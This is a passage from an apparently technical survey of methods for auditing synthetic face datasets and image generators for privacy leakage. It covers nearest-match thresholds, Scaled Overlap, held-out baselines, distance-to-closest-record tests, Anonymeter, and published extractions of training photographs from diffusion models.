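| SFace2 | FFHQ | No | 1.1% | 85.2% | 97.4% |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% |
| SFace2 | CelebA | No | 0.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

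The search gives a leakage of 100% from WebFace4M for both CemiFace, which contains copies of WebFace4M photographs, and SynFace, which was made without WebFace4M. All nine synthetic collections scored 100%, or very nearly, against both CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M with every matcher the researchers used. In the negative controls, which paired synthetic collections with real photographs not used to make them, this is phantom leakage.

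For the other two real collections, measured leakage depends heavily on the matcher. HyperFace's leakage from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is 0.3% of its faces with IResNet18 and 97.4% with EdgeFace, so a developer advertising privacy and a critic could each pick the matcher that suited them. With IResNet18, phantom leakage from CelebA and FFHQ was only 0.2% to 2%, so not every search finds leakage everywhere.

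The percentages still contain some information about the training data. When the researchers averaged the scores of all five matchers, the six synthetic collections whose generators had trained on FFHQ scored 26% to 77% against it, while the three others scored 23% to 25%. The pattern was reversed for CelebA. The two collections whose generators had trained on it scored 9% and 12%, while the other seven scored 14% to 38%. CelebA was only a small part of the training data for those two, which may explain why training on it did not visibly raise their scores.

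### A border-control threshold for half a million comparisons

Phantom leakage occurs mainly because the search picks the best match from hundreds of thousands of comparisons but uses a threshold meant for a single comparison. The threshold lets 0.1% of comparisons between strangers pass, a rate taken from guidelines for automated passport gates by Frontex, the EU's border agency. A gate compares a traveller with one passport photograph. A search of CASIA-WebFace makes 494,000 comparisons for each generated face, so about 494 of them should pass by chance.

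To keep the chance of a false match below 1% in a search this large, the threshold would need an FMR of about 1 in 49 million. The researchers set theirs on the standard test pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs. Only 3,000 of those pairs show different people, so the three most similar determine the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. Comparing all the photographs in LFW with one another would give only about 88 million pairs, barely enough to measure a rate of 1 in 49 million.

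Three pairs are too few to set even the weaker threshold reliably, which may help explain why the matchers disagree so much. The 2025 survey notes that LFW contains mislabelled images. If a matcher's highest-scoring pairs of supposed strangers are really one person under two names, its threshold will be far too high. This could be why IResNet18 found so few matches in CelebA and FFHQ. Its FFHQ results imply an FMR of around 1 in 5 million, thousands of times lower than the nominal rate.

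But the threshold and the number of comparisons cannot explain all of the results. CASIA-WebFace is only about two and a half times as large as CelebA, yet IResNet18 matched under 2% of the faces in each synthetic collection to CelebA and practically all of them to CASIA-WebFace. The photographs themselves must also matter. A few masked, blurred or badly cropped pictures could match nearly every generated face, and a large collection scraped from the web probably has more of them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also observe that generated faces are structurally closest to CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, regardless of which generator made them.

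A proposed replacement metric, Scaled Overlap, accounts for how similar real strangers already are. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply defending the old procedure.

### People who are in both collections

The best argument for the search is that a collection the developers never used may still contain people the generator saw. CASIA-WebFace contains photographs from IMDb, and WebFace4M contains the results of Google searches for names from IMDb and another database, so the two collections share many celebrities. If a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace memorizes an actor, its pictures of the actor will match WebFace4M too. The actor's training data caused that resemblance, so the match is not due to chance, even though the matching photograph in WebFace4M played no part in training.

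Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, used a face matcher to find the two closest photographs in MS1MV2, a collection of celebrity photographs, for each of 12,000 images in the LFW test. People then checked all 24,000 pairs by eye. They found that 2,009 of the people in LFW, or 47%, were also in MS1MV2, and that 384 LFW images had a duplicate or near-duplicate there. *Double Trouble?* (2024) also reports duplicate photographs across face collections, mostly between CASIA-WebFace and a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

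Overlap could therefore plausibly explain some of the matches between SFace2, whose generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, and WebFace4M. It cannot explain the results for SynFace and Syn-Multi-PIE. Their generators trained only on FFHQ, a set of photographs from Flickr, and did not take their identities from a face-recognition network trained on celebrities. Some of the people in FFHQ may be famous, but overlap could produce 100% leakage only if practically every generated face belonged to a person in both collections. Even LFW and MS1MV2 share less than half of LFW's people, so nearly all of these matches must have another cause.

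Overlap still matters when investigating a single match. Before calling the match a phantom, an auditor would have to check that the person appears nowhere in the generator's training data. Names are not reliable for this check. For example, Wu and colleagues found Arnold Schwarzenegger listed as three different people in MS1MV2.

### Tracing a face matcher back to its data

Earlier in 2026, much the same group tried to detect leakage without comparing individual faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) took a face matcher trained on synthetic faces and tried to work out which synthetic collection it had trained on and which real photographs had been used to make that collection.

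A matcher learns to push different people's embeddings apart, and it should do this best for the people it trained on. The researchers therefore took 500 people from each candidate collection and averaged their embeddings. They then measured x, the average similarity between this centre and the embeddings of 500 other people from the same collection. An unusually low x suggests that the matcher trained on that collection. They expressed how unusual it was as:

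z = 0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD

The median is that of the other candidate collections, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of their values from it.

Researchers trained 11 matchers, each on a different synthetic collection, and the lowest z identified the right collection every time. They then checked seven real collections, and in 6 of the 11 cases the lowest z belonged to one that the generator had trained on.

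The attack was right for 6 of the 11 synthetic collections, while picking one of the seven candidates at random would have been right for about 2. Always answering "FFHQ" would have been right for 7, because that many came from generators trained at least partly on FFHQ. Overlap between real collections may also have misled the attack. For a matcher trained on Digi2Real, CASIA-WebFace got the lowest score, although the generator's developers had not used it. The researchers suggest this is because its people also appear in collections the developers had used.

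Even when the attack gives a correct answer, it identifies only a collection, which may contain hundreds of thousands of people. To trace a matcher back to real identities, the researchers suggest combining the attack with Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's nearest-match search. Later the same year, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found phantom leakage in that search.

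## Can a baseline of real people separate leakage from ordinary similarity?

An auditor can avoid mistaking chance resemblance for leakage by running the same search on real people who were not in the generator's training set. For each of these people, the auditor finds the closest training face and scores the similarity. The generator has no influence on these scores, so they measure how much resemblance arises without memorization. If generated faces are closer to the training set than the held-out people are, the excess is evidence of leakage.

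A reference group of held-out people corrects for much that a fixed threshold misses. The same matcher searches the same photographs for both groups, so a large collection, a weak matcher or a masked photograph that matches everybody raises the held-out people's scores too.

### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. "Data-copying" is their term for a generator that outputs training examples or slight variations of them. The test needs the training set T, held-out examples from the same source, and generated examples. For each held-out or generated example x, the researchers compute the distance to the closest training example:

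d(x) = min over t in T of ‖x − t‖²

Let A be this distance for a random held-out example and B the distance for a random generated one. The quantity of interest is the probability that the generated example is further away:

Δ = P(B > A)

If the generator copies nothing and has learned the population perfectly, a generated example is another draw from that population. The two distances are then equally likely to be the larger one, so Δ is 1/2. A value well below 1/2 suggests copying, and a value well above it suggests that the generator imitates the population badly.

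Estimating Δ is a matter of counting pairs. Suppose three held-out faces lie at distances of 5, 6 and 9 from their closest training faces, and three generated faces at 2, 3 and 7. The generated face is further away in two of the nine possible pairs (7 against 5, and 7 against 6), so the estimate is 2/9, or 0.22. Statisticians call the count the Mann-Whitney U statistic. With m generated and n held-out examples, U averages mn/2 if Δ is 1/2, and the test expresses the departure from that average in standard deviations:

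Z = (U − mn/2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Z measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. The same estimate of 0.45 gives a Z of about −3.9 with 1,000 examples of each kind and about −12 with 10,000.

When Meehan and colleagues forced a simple generator to copy its training data, several established quality scores hardly changed. These scores compare generated and training examples in aggregate, so a generator that reproduced its whole training set would score very well.

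A single Δ for the whole output can mislead, because a generator may copy in one region and produce poor samples in another. A generator the researchers trained on handwritten digits had a Z of −8.5 in one region, indicating copying, and +3.3 in another, indicating poor samples. They therefore group similar examples into cells, run the test in each cell and average the results. This requires many held-out examples. For a generator of photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and sailing ships, they had only 50 per subject, enough for three cells.

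Even with cells, the test can miss a lot of copying. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a generator of points in a plane that sometimes copied one of 20 points from its 2,000 training points and otherwise produced badly scattered ones. In the test, the scattered points cancelled out the copies. Without cells, the test did not detect copying even when 40% of the output was copied. With 5 or 10 cells it detected copying at 40% but not at 30%, and with 20 cells at 30% but not at 20%.

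Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking each training point separately. An output counts as a copy of training point x if it falls inside a ball B around x for which:

q(B) ≥ λ · p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

Here q(B) is the probability that the generator's output lands in the ball, and p(B) is the probability that a fresh real example does. With λ set to 20 and γ to 1 in 4,000, the generator counts as copying only if its outputs land in a very small neighbourhood at least 20 times as often as real examples do. This method detected copying at every rate tested, from 10% upwards, and did not flag a perfect generator. Webster and colleagues' attack on face generators similarly flags people whom a generator produces unusually often.

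The hard part is estimating p(B), because a ball this small contains an average of 0.5 of the 2,000 training points. The researchers therefore had to extrapolate from larger balls, which is feasible for points in a plane but much harder for face embeddings of 512 numbers.

### Scaled Overlap

Makers of synthetic face collections usually train on all the photographs they have, which leaves nobody to hold out. Borsukiewicz and colleagues adapted the data-copying test to this situation by using the people in the real collection as their own reference. For each real photograph, they find the most similar photograph of a *different* person in the same collection. For each generated face, they find the most similar real photograph. They average the scores of five matchers, so that the errors of any one matter less, and combine the results into a measure they call Scaled Overlap (SO):

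SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of the generated faces' best scores, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose best score is below x. The integral is the probability that a random generated face has a higher best score than a random real photograph. If the two distributions are the same, f_S is the derivative of F_R, and the integral is F_R²/2 evaluated from F_R = 0 to F_R = 1, which is 1/2. A score of 50 therefore means that generated faces are as close to real people as real people are to each other. Copying raises the score because the score is based on similarity, whereas Meehan and colleagues used distance.

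The researchers also compute an identity-level score by averaging the embeddings of all the pictures of each person, real or synthetic, and comparing the averages. Averaging smooths out differences in pose and lighting, so a slight resemblance to one real person that recurs in every picture becomes easy to see.

| Synthetic collection | Real collection | Used to make it? | Image-level SO | Identity-level SO |
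|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues scored 36 pairings of a synthetic and a real collection. In 20 of them, the real collection was not used to make the synthetic one, and none of these scored above 50 at either level. This improves greatly on the nearest-match search, which found 100% leakage in many of the same pairings. Of the other 16 pairings, the top three in the table scored above 50 at the identity level. This is unsurprising for SFace2 and IDNet, whose generators were trained to produce images of specific people from CASIA-WebFace on request.

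Scores just below 50 are hard to interpret. IDiff-Face scored 47.6 against WebFace4M, which its developers did not use, while CemiFace scored only 44.4 against the photographs its generator trained on.

*CemiFace* (Sun, Patras and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train face recognition on faces generated at a chosen similarity to an "identity centre", partly to reduce the privacy problems of real photographs. CemiFace's high score led Borsukiewicz and colleagues to find that it contains five copies of one real photograph for each identity. *DCFace* had already used five copies of one picture to shift the average of each identity, but that picture was generated.

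Removing the copies lowers CemiFace's image-level score from 53.7 to 49 and its identity-level score from 93.3 to 89, so the copies explain little of the identity leakage. The remaining pictures are individually about as close to real photographs as a stranger's would be, but the average of each identity's pictures is unusually close to a real person.

### How many copies can an average hide?

To test the measure, Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace pictures, after removing those photographs from the real collection. The score rose in a straight line with the share of real photographs, p:

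SO(p) = (1 − p) × SO of the synthetic pictures + p × SO of the added photographs

An added photograph usually matches other photographs of the same person, so its SO is close to 100. The exception is FFHQ, which the researchers treat as having one photograph per person. Once they remove the added photograph from FFHQ, it can match only strangers, so it behaves like a photograph of a held-out person. The FFHQ results support using 50 as the no-leakage point for real faces.

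CemiFace provides an independent check of the formula. Copies make up 5 of every 55 pictures, or 9.1%. If the copies score 100 and the rest score 49, the formula gives 53.6. The measured score was 53.7.

The same formula shows how little a few copied people change the score. HyperFace scored 14.7 against WebFace4M. Replacing 1% of HyperFace's 640,000 pictures (6,400) with real photographs would raise the score to at most 15.6. The table shows what share of a collection would have to be copies for the score to pass 50.

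| Score without copies | Collection with about this score | Copies needed to pass 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | HyperFace against CelebA | 50% |
| 14.7 | HyperFace against WebFace4M | 41% |
| 29.7 | SFace2 against CASIA-WebFace | 29% |
| 49 | CemiFace without its copies, against WebFace4M | 2% |

An auditor sees only the final score. A score of 15.6 could come from a collection with 6,400 copies, or from one with no copies but slightly more realistic faces. A score of exactly 50 could come from a perfect generator, or from a poor one with two copies in every five pictures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues advise developers to aim for a score close to 50 without exceeding it, and the poor generator would meet that target. They do say that the score describes a whole collection, and that finding individual leaked people still requires direct comparison and manual inspection.

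They would also set the limit slightly below 50, because mislabelled photographs raise the scores of the real collection and make leakage harder to detect.

Looking at the highest scores separately helps somewhat. The collections whose generators had trained on CASIA-WebFace contained many faces very close to its photographs, while the others contained far fewer. Borsukiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization. But a generator also learns the lighting, cropping and mix of people in its training photographs, and this could produce the same pattern even if the generator memorized no one.

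### An audit with 661 patients held out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people they could hold out of training for *FaceKit*, a set of tools for measuring the facial features of people with rare genetic diseases. It includes a generator that draws faces typical of any of 50 conditions, trained on 4,559 photographs of patients, many of them children. If someone could recognize a patient in a generated face, the leak would be serious, because the label used to generate the face would also reveal the patient's diagnosis.

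The released generator had trained on every photograph, so the researchers trained a second one in the same way on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held out 957 photographs of the other 661. Dividing the collection by patient mattered because a held-out photograph of a training patient would have matched that patient closely and made the reference far too lenient.

They then generated five images for every held-out photograph, and software detected a face in 4,746 of these images. For each generated and each held-out face, they found the closest training photograph of someone with the same syndrome. Because the search was the same for both groups, any resemblance due to the syndrome affects both.

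The researchers used the held-out patients to set their thresholds. The 1% threshold, for example, is the distance that 1% of the held-out photographs fall below. If generated faces are no closer to the training patients than the held-out patients are, no more than about 1% of the generated faces should fall below it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three face matchers and with LPIPS, which measures how similar two whole images look.

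| Held-out photographs flagged | ArcFace | AdaFace | LVFace | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.65% | 0.78% | 0.65% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 6.09% | 7.42% | 6.01% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

None of the face matchers flagged generated faces more often than held-out patients. At the 1% threshold, they flagged six to eight generated faces, compared with about 47 if they had flagged them at the same rate as held-out patients.

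A threshold taken from another study would have given a very different result. With ArcFace, 20% of the held-out photographs had a similarity score of at least 0.46 with a training patient, even though each condition had only 72 training photographs on average. Boddeti and colleagues used an ArcFace threshold of 0.2125 for ordinary photographs. If the two versions of ArcFace give similar scores, that threshold would have flagged more than a fifth of the patients the generator never saw.

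The matchers could still tell patients apart. Chen and colleagues compared each of 309 pairs of photographs with 30 photographs of other patients with the same condition. The two photographs in a pair showed the same patient and were taken less than six months apart, because children's faces change quickly. All three matchers placed the pair closest together about 98% of the time.

LPIPS flagged more generated pictures than real ones at every threshold from 2% upwards, but it barely distinguishes one patient from another. Its distances between two photographs of the same patient had almost the same distribution as its distances between photographs of different patients, with an overlap of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical. For the face matchers, the overlap was about 0.06. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator had picked up the general look of the photographs, such as their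 texture and lighting. The result at the 1% threshold supports this, because near copies of particular photographs should show up there, and LPIPS flagged no more generated pictures than real ones.

The researchers found no relationship between the number of training patients in a condition, which ranged from 13 to 242, and how close the generated faces came to the training faces, although a generator might be expected to memorize more when it has fewer patients to learn from. For the four smallest groups, the probability that a generated face was closer than a held-out one was 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the matcher. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out memorization.

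The audit has other limits. The 1% threshold depends on the ten or so closest held-out photographs. The flagged rate is per generated picture, and anyone can generate as many pictures as they like from a released model. At a rate of 0.15%, a million pictures would include about 1,500 flagged faces. The released generator was also trained on the 661 held-out patients, and the audit could not measure how exposed they are in it.

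### Would a bad generator pass?

The FaceKit result is suspiciously good. If the generated faces were like new photographs of patients, about 1% of them should have fallen below the 1% threshold, but only 0.15% did. One explanation is that the closest held-out patients were siblings of training patients, or the same patients entered twice. Another is that the generated faces are slightly unrealistic in a way that makes them farther from all real faces.

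Chen and colleagues report evidence for the second explanation. They computed adversarial accuracy, the share of faces that are closer to another face in their own set than to any face in the other set, averaged over the generated and real sets. It would be 0.5 if generated and real faces were indistinguishable, but it was between 0.90 and 0.94. However, facial measurements such as the distance between the eyes had similar distributions in generated and real faces.

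A generator that produces unrealistic faces would therefore pass this test even if it reproduced a few people. Likewise, a collection of blurred faces could score close to 0 on Scaled Overlap. The low flagged rate in the FaceKit audit does limit the number of close copies, since only six to eight faces were below the 1% threshold. Anyone with access to the photographs could learn more than the rate shows by comparing those faces with their nearest training patients. But an imperfect likeness of a patient could fall outside the threshold and still be recognizable to a parent.

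To cancel out the effect of realism, Chen and colleagues subtracted one adversarial accuracy from another:

privacy loss = accuracy(held-out, generated) − accuracy(training, generated)

Unrealistic faces are easy to tell apart from both groups of patients, so the difference should be near zero unless the generated faces resemble the training patients more than the other group. The loss was 0.012 to 0.020, and only the AdaFace figure was clearly above zero. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a slight shift towards the training patients as a whole.

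Even that shift may be an artifact of sampling. The comparison included all the held-out photographs but only 1,000 of the 3,602 training photographs, chosen at random. A held-out photograph was therefore more likely than a training photograph to have another photograph of the same patient in its own set. This makes held-out patients look more distinct from generated faces and raises the loss even without leakage. The sampling also left out 72% of the training photographs, so the original of a copied photograph would usually have been missing from the comparison.

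Lack of variety causes the opposite error. A generator that draws mostly typical faces, as StyleGAN2 did in Tinsley and colleagues' study, can come closer to the training set than a varied group of held-out people does, even if it has memorized nobody. Meehan and colleagues found a similar effect in a photograph generator, which scored as copying until they allowed it nearly its full variety.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined 41 generators, some trained on FFHQ. They found clear cases of memorization, mostly on CIFAR10, a small set of simple images. But they concluded that no existing measure, including the data-copying test, could distinguish memorization from poor learning or from a loss of variety in the generated images.

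### Distance to the closest record

Hospitals, banks and statistical offices sometimes publish synthetic tables, whose rows describe invented people, and they also need to know whether these tables expose anyone in the original records. The most popular check is distance to the closest record (DCR), which measures how far each synthetic row is from the nearest training row. In the usual test, a synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as that of a held-out table of real people.

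This test can easily miss copies. If 4% of the synthetic rows were exact copies and the rest were far from any real row, the 5th percentile would fall among the distant rows and the table would pass.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, compared the DCR test with membership inference. For each of 100 unusual people per dataset, they trained many generators, half with that person's record and half without. They then trained a classifier to tell from a synthetic table whether its generator had been trained on the record. Across nine combinations of dataset and generator, almost all the synthetic tables passed the DCR test. Yet for some people the classifier achieved an AUC of at least 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. It did equally well on tables that passed a stricter test and on tables that failed it.

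Ordinary people were also at risk. When Yao and colleagues ran their attack on all 1,000 people in one training set, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

Distance between records can miss leakage even for the most exposed person in a dataset. In a US census dataset, only one record gave the native country as "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained on that record produced the value in 92% of their synthetic tables, while generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value would know that the person was in the training data. But the country is only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic rows that contained it were not the closest to the real record. Similarly, a face matcher might give a low score to a generated face with a training patient's unusual birthmark, even though the birthmark could identify that patient.

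### Control records

A variant of DCR, described in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), is less easily skewed by unrealistic data. It measures the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to a held-out one. An unrealistic record is about equally far from both, so the share should stay near 50% if the two sets are the same size. The FaceKit photographs are unevenly divided, so if a generator copied nobody, the closest match to its images should be a training photograph about 79% of the time.

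The result depends on which records the search starts from. *ReMIA* (2026) starts from the training records and computes the share that are closer to a synthetic record than to a held-out one. If the synthetic data is unrealistic, its records are far from all real records, so the share falls below 50% and can hide copies.

Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use control records in a different way. Their tool, Anonymeter, plays an attacker who has the synthetic table and tries to guess facts about real people. For example, the attacker may know a man's age, sex and postcode and guess how many heart attacks he has had from the most similar synthetic row. Anonymeter makes such guesses about people in the training data and about control people the generator never saw, then computes:

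R = (r_train − r_control) ÷ (1 − r_control)

r_train and r_control are the shares of correct guesses. Suppose the attacker is right about 90 of 100 training people and 80 of 100 control people. The attacker can only be right about control people through general patterns, such as older men having more heart attacks. The 10 extra correct guesses about training people are the leak. A perfect attacker would be right about all 100 training people, 20 more than the control, so R is 10/20, or 0.5.

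Giomi and colleagues tested the tool by mixing known shares of training records into real records of other people and running the attacks on the result. The measured risk was about zero with no training records and rose in proportion to their share. For most attacks, it matched that share once the attacker knew 10 to 20 facts about each person. One type of attack, which tries to link two partial records of the same person, did much worse. On the census data, its measured risk was no more than 20% even when a large share of the records were training records.

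Anonymeter also compares each attack with a set of random guesses. If the attack does no better, Anonymeter discards the result instead of reporting a low risk. In one set of tests on synthetic hospital data, only 24% of the attacks that tried to single out an individual beat random guessing. Without this check, the results of the other 76% could have been mistaken for evidence of privacy.

An auditor could apply the same design to faces by searching one pool of generated faces for every training patient and every held-out patient, then comparing the shares that find a match. Poor pictures would lower both shares. The comparison would still detect only a fairly large leak. With FaceKit's 2,547 training and 661 held-out patients, and a 1% chance that a stranger has a match in the pool, the two shares would have to differ by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 22 training patients, to be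 distinguishable from chance. If the generator reproduced only five patients, the auditor would have to find them by looking at the closest pairs.

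## What do extracted training photographs prove about people?

A generated face can match a real woman's by chance. A picture is very unlikely to also match the tilt of her head, the curtain behind her and the crop at her shoulder in a single training photograph by coincidence. Near copies of training photographs are therefore the strongest evidence that a model has memorized someone. Researchers call recovering these copies from a model "extraction".

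A close match to a training picture is stronger evidence of memorization when the picture is more detailed. When Nasr and colleagues searched the output of models trained on CIFAR-10 for images within a pixel distance of 0.05 of a training picture, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. A portrait against a white wall has some of the same weakness, because only the face, hair and clothes provide evidence.

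Near copies also hold up well against controls. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, examined 29 small generators whose copies they could count directly. Of these, 24 copied essentially nothing, yet the data-copying test, read in the usual way, raised the alarm about ten of them. To correct for generators that merely prefer typical pictures, Majhi and Bagchi pooled the training pictures with an equal number of held-out ones, dealt out the labels "training" and "held-out" again at random many times, and recomputed the score each time:

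p = (1 + number of relabellings that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of relabellings)

Even with this control, a score based on whether each output's nearest neighbour was a training picture flagged seven of the 24. Those seven probably leaned towards their training data, but they did not copy it. Another score counted only outputs extremely close to a training picture and subtracted those equally close to a held-out one. It flagged all four generators that copied heavily and none of the 24.

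### A search through 175 million pictures

The best-known extraction of photographs is the 2023 experiment by Nasr and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million captioned images. They could not try every caption, so they looked for pictures that occurred many times in the training data. Because comparing all the images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, they compared embeddings from CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, starting from different random noise each time.

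A model that composes new pictures should produce a different one each time. The researchers therefore predicted that the model was reproducing a training image if at least 10 of the 500 outputs were nearly identical to one another. This filter needs only the captions of the training pictures, not the pictures themselves.

Ordinary pixel distance was a poor guide because many unrelated outputs scored as similar just for having the same grey background. The researchers therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. Suppose two portraits of different people share a backdrop and differ only in the two tiles that contain the face, by 0.3 in each. The distance over the whole picture is √(2 × 0.3² ÷ 16), or about 0.11, which looks like a close match, but the tile-based distance is 0.3.

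Nasr and colleagues then compared the flagged outputs with the training images, this time over the whole picture, and counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy. That is loose enough to accept the two portraits in the example, so they also inspected the 1,000 top-ranked outputs by eye. They found 94 copies by distance and 13 more by eye. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. The copies they print are all within 0.05 of the originals. For comparison, saving a picture as a moderately compressed JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

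The filter's 50 most confident predictions were all copies. When it was set loosely enough to find every copy, more than half of the pictures it flagged were still copies.

A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images, or roughly 60 photographs. None of these is a chance resemblance. But they came from 350,000 captions chosen because their pictures were unusually common in the training data, so they can't be used to estimate how often models memorize people in general.

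### How much of a picture makes a copy?

Somepalli and colleagues reported a much higher rate at about the same time. They sampled 9,000 captions from a training subset of 12 million images, generated one picture from each, and found copied content in 170 of them, or 1.9%. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) notes that a typical picture in that subset occurred about 11 times.

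Much of the difference comes from what the two groups counted as a copy. Somepalli and colleagues used SSCD, a copy-detection network that gives similar embeddings to a picture and edited versions of it. They counted an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image was above 0.5. An output can reach that score by repeating a sofa, a poster or the layout of a room while the rest of the picture is new. SSCD therefore catches copying that pixel comparisons miss, but a match may come only from the background, which is not evidence that the model memorized a person.

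A caption can also make a model's output resemble a photograph that the model never saw. If somebody prompts a model with the caption of a photograph of a red sofa, the output will look more like that photograph than like a random picture, because both show a red sofa. Majhi and Bagchi took 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion had not memorized and tested whether the output for each caption was unusually close to its source image, compared with random images. The test wrongly flagged 596 of them as memorized.

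For a fair control, Majhi and Bagchi scored outputs from unmemorized captions against those captions' own source images. They used those scores as the baseline for testing 61 images that other researchers had already traced in Stable Diffusion's output. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 5%, 36 of the 61 passed. The usual cut-off of 0.5 flagged 39, and only one of the 2,365 control outputs exceeded it, so the simple cut-off did fairly well on this benchmark even though it comes with no error rate.

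The same 61 images show how strict a pixel test is. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,826 pictures from the prompts known to trigger these images. Only 39 matched a training image almost pixel for pixel, and those 39 were copies of just five images. Most of the other pictures reproduced the original's layout. Only a few of the 61 images are portraits, so the results are better evidence about copying in general than about copying of people.

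### Working backwards from a photograph

A search that samples outputs can miss a memorized photograph. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, start from the photograph instead. An optimizer looks for a range of starting noise from which the model always reproduces the picture, judged by SSCD, and for text-to-image models it searches for a prompt as well. If the range has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each noise value i, the score is:

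score = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

Ordinary noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a score of 0. A score near 0 indicates memorization because the photograph would appear from almost any starting noise. A photograph with a high score appears only from very unusual noise.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on 76 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was known to copy and on 50 random training images as controls. Without the captions, the score identified 84% of the copied images at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, which means no false alarms among the 50 controls.

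The measure does less well on faces outside the training set. In a test with 6,000 photographs from FFHQ, some of these faces scored as more memorized than some training faces. Ma and colleagues conclude that memorization differs from membership in the training set. But on the causal definition, a model cannot have memorized a photograph that played no part in its training, so the score must partly reflect how easy a face is for the model to generate.

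Ma and colleagues' optimizer is given the photograph it searches for, whereas Nasr and colleagues count a picture as extracted only if the method did not have it as an input. The optimizer succeeded on every face Ma and colleagues tried, so only the score, not success itself, can help tell whether a face was memorized. An auditor who used the optimizer on people would need scores for held-out faces before calling any score low.

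### Why some photographs come out and others don't

Duplication in the training data is a major cause of near copies. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near duplicates in that data. They had searched among duplicated pictures, so this alone couldn't show that duplication was a cause, but later experiments did. Ma and colleagues trained models on 6,000 FFHQ faces and repeated 600 of them 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. The repeated faces scored markedly higher on the team's measure of memorization, and the same happened with a set of 2,500 celebrity portraits.

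Web collections contain many duplicates. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) estimates that 625 to 682 million of the two billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion are near duplicates, depending on the method.

Captions matter about as much as repetition of the picture, according to follow-up work by Somepalli and colleagues described in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). They found that models that take text prompts often copied training images, while models without prompts did so much less. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that exactly copied images were more likely than other duplicated images to have repeated captions too. These findings suggest that the people most exposed are those with an official portrait that many websites publish under the same name.

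A photograph that occurs only once in the training data can sometimes be extracted too. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and recovered three, each of which occurred once. The same method extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion in 10,000 attempts. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

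### Has removing duplicates worked?

Removing duplicates before training greatly reduces exact copies, at least in large models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports that removing near duplicates cut the number of probable copies about fivefold in small models trained for the test. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-10, where Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of the 50,000 images and the number they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986.

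Webster compared released models and distinguished exact copies from "template" copies, which reproduce a training picture except for one region, such as the carpet in a shop's photograph of a living room.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
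| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

The last two rows come from much shorter searches, which reused prompts found with Stable Diffusion 1, so their totals are not comparable with the first two. Within each row, though, the models trained on cleaned data produced more template copies than exact ones. Software that looks for duplicates compares whole pictures, so it does not flag a thousand shop photographs of the same room with different carpets, although the model is trained on that room a thousand times.

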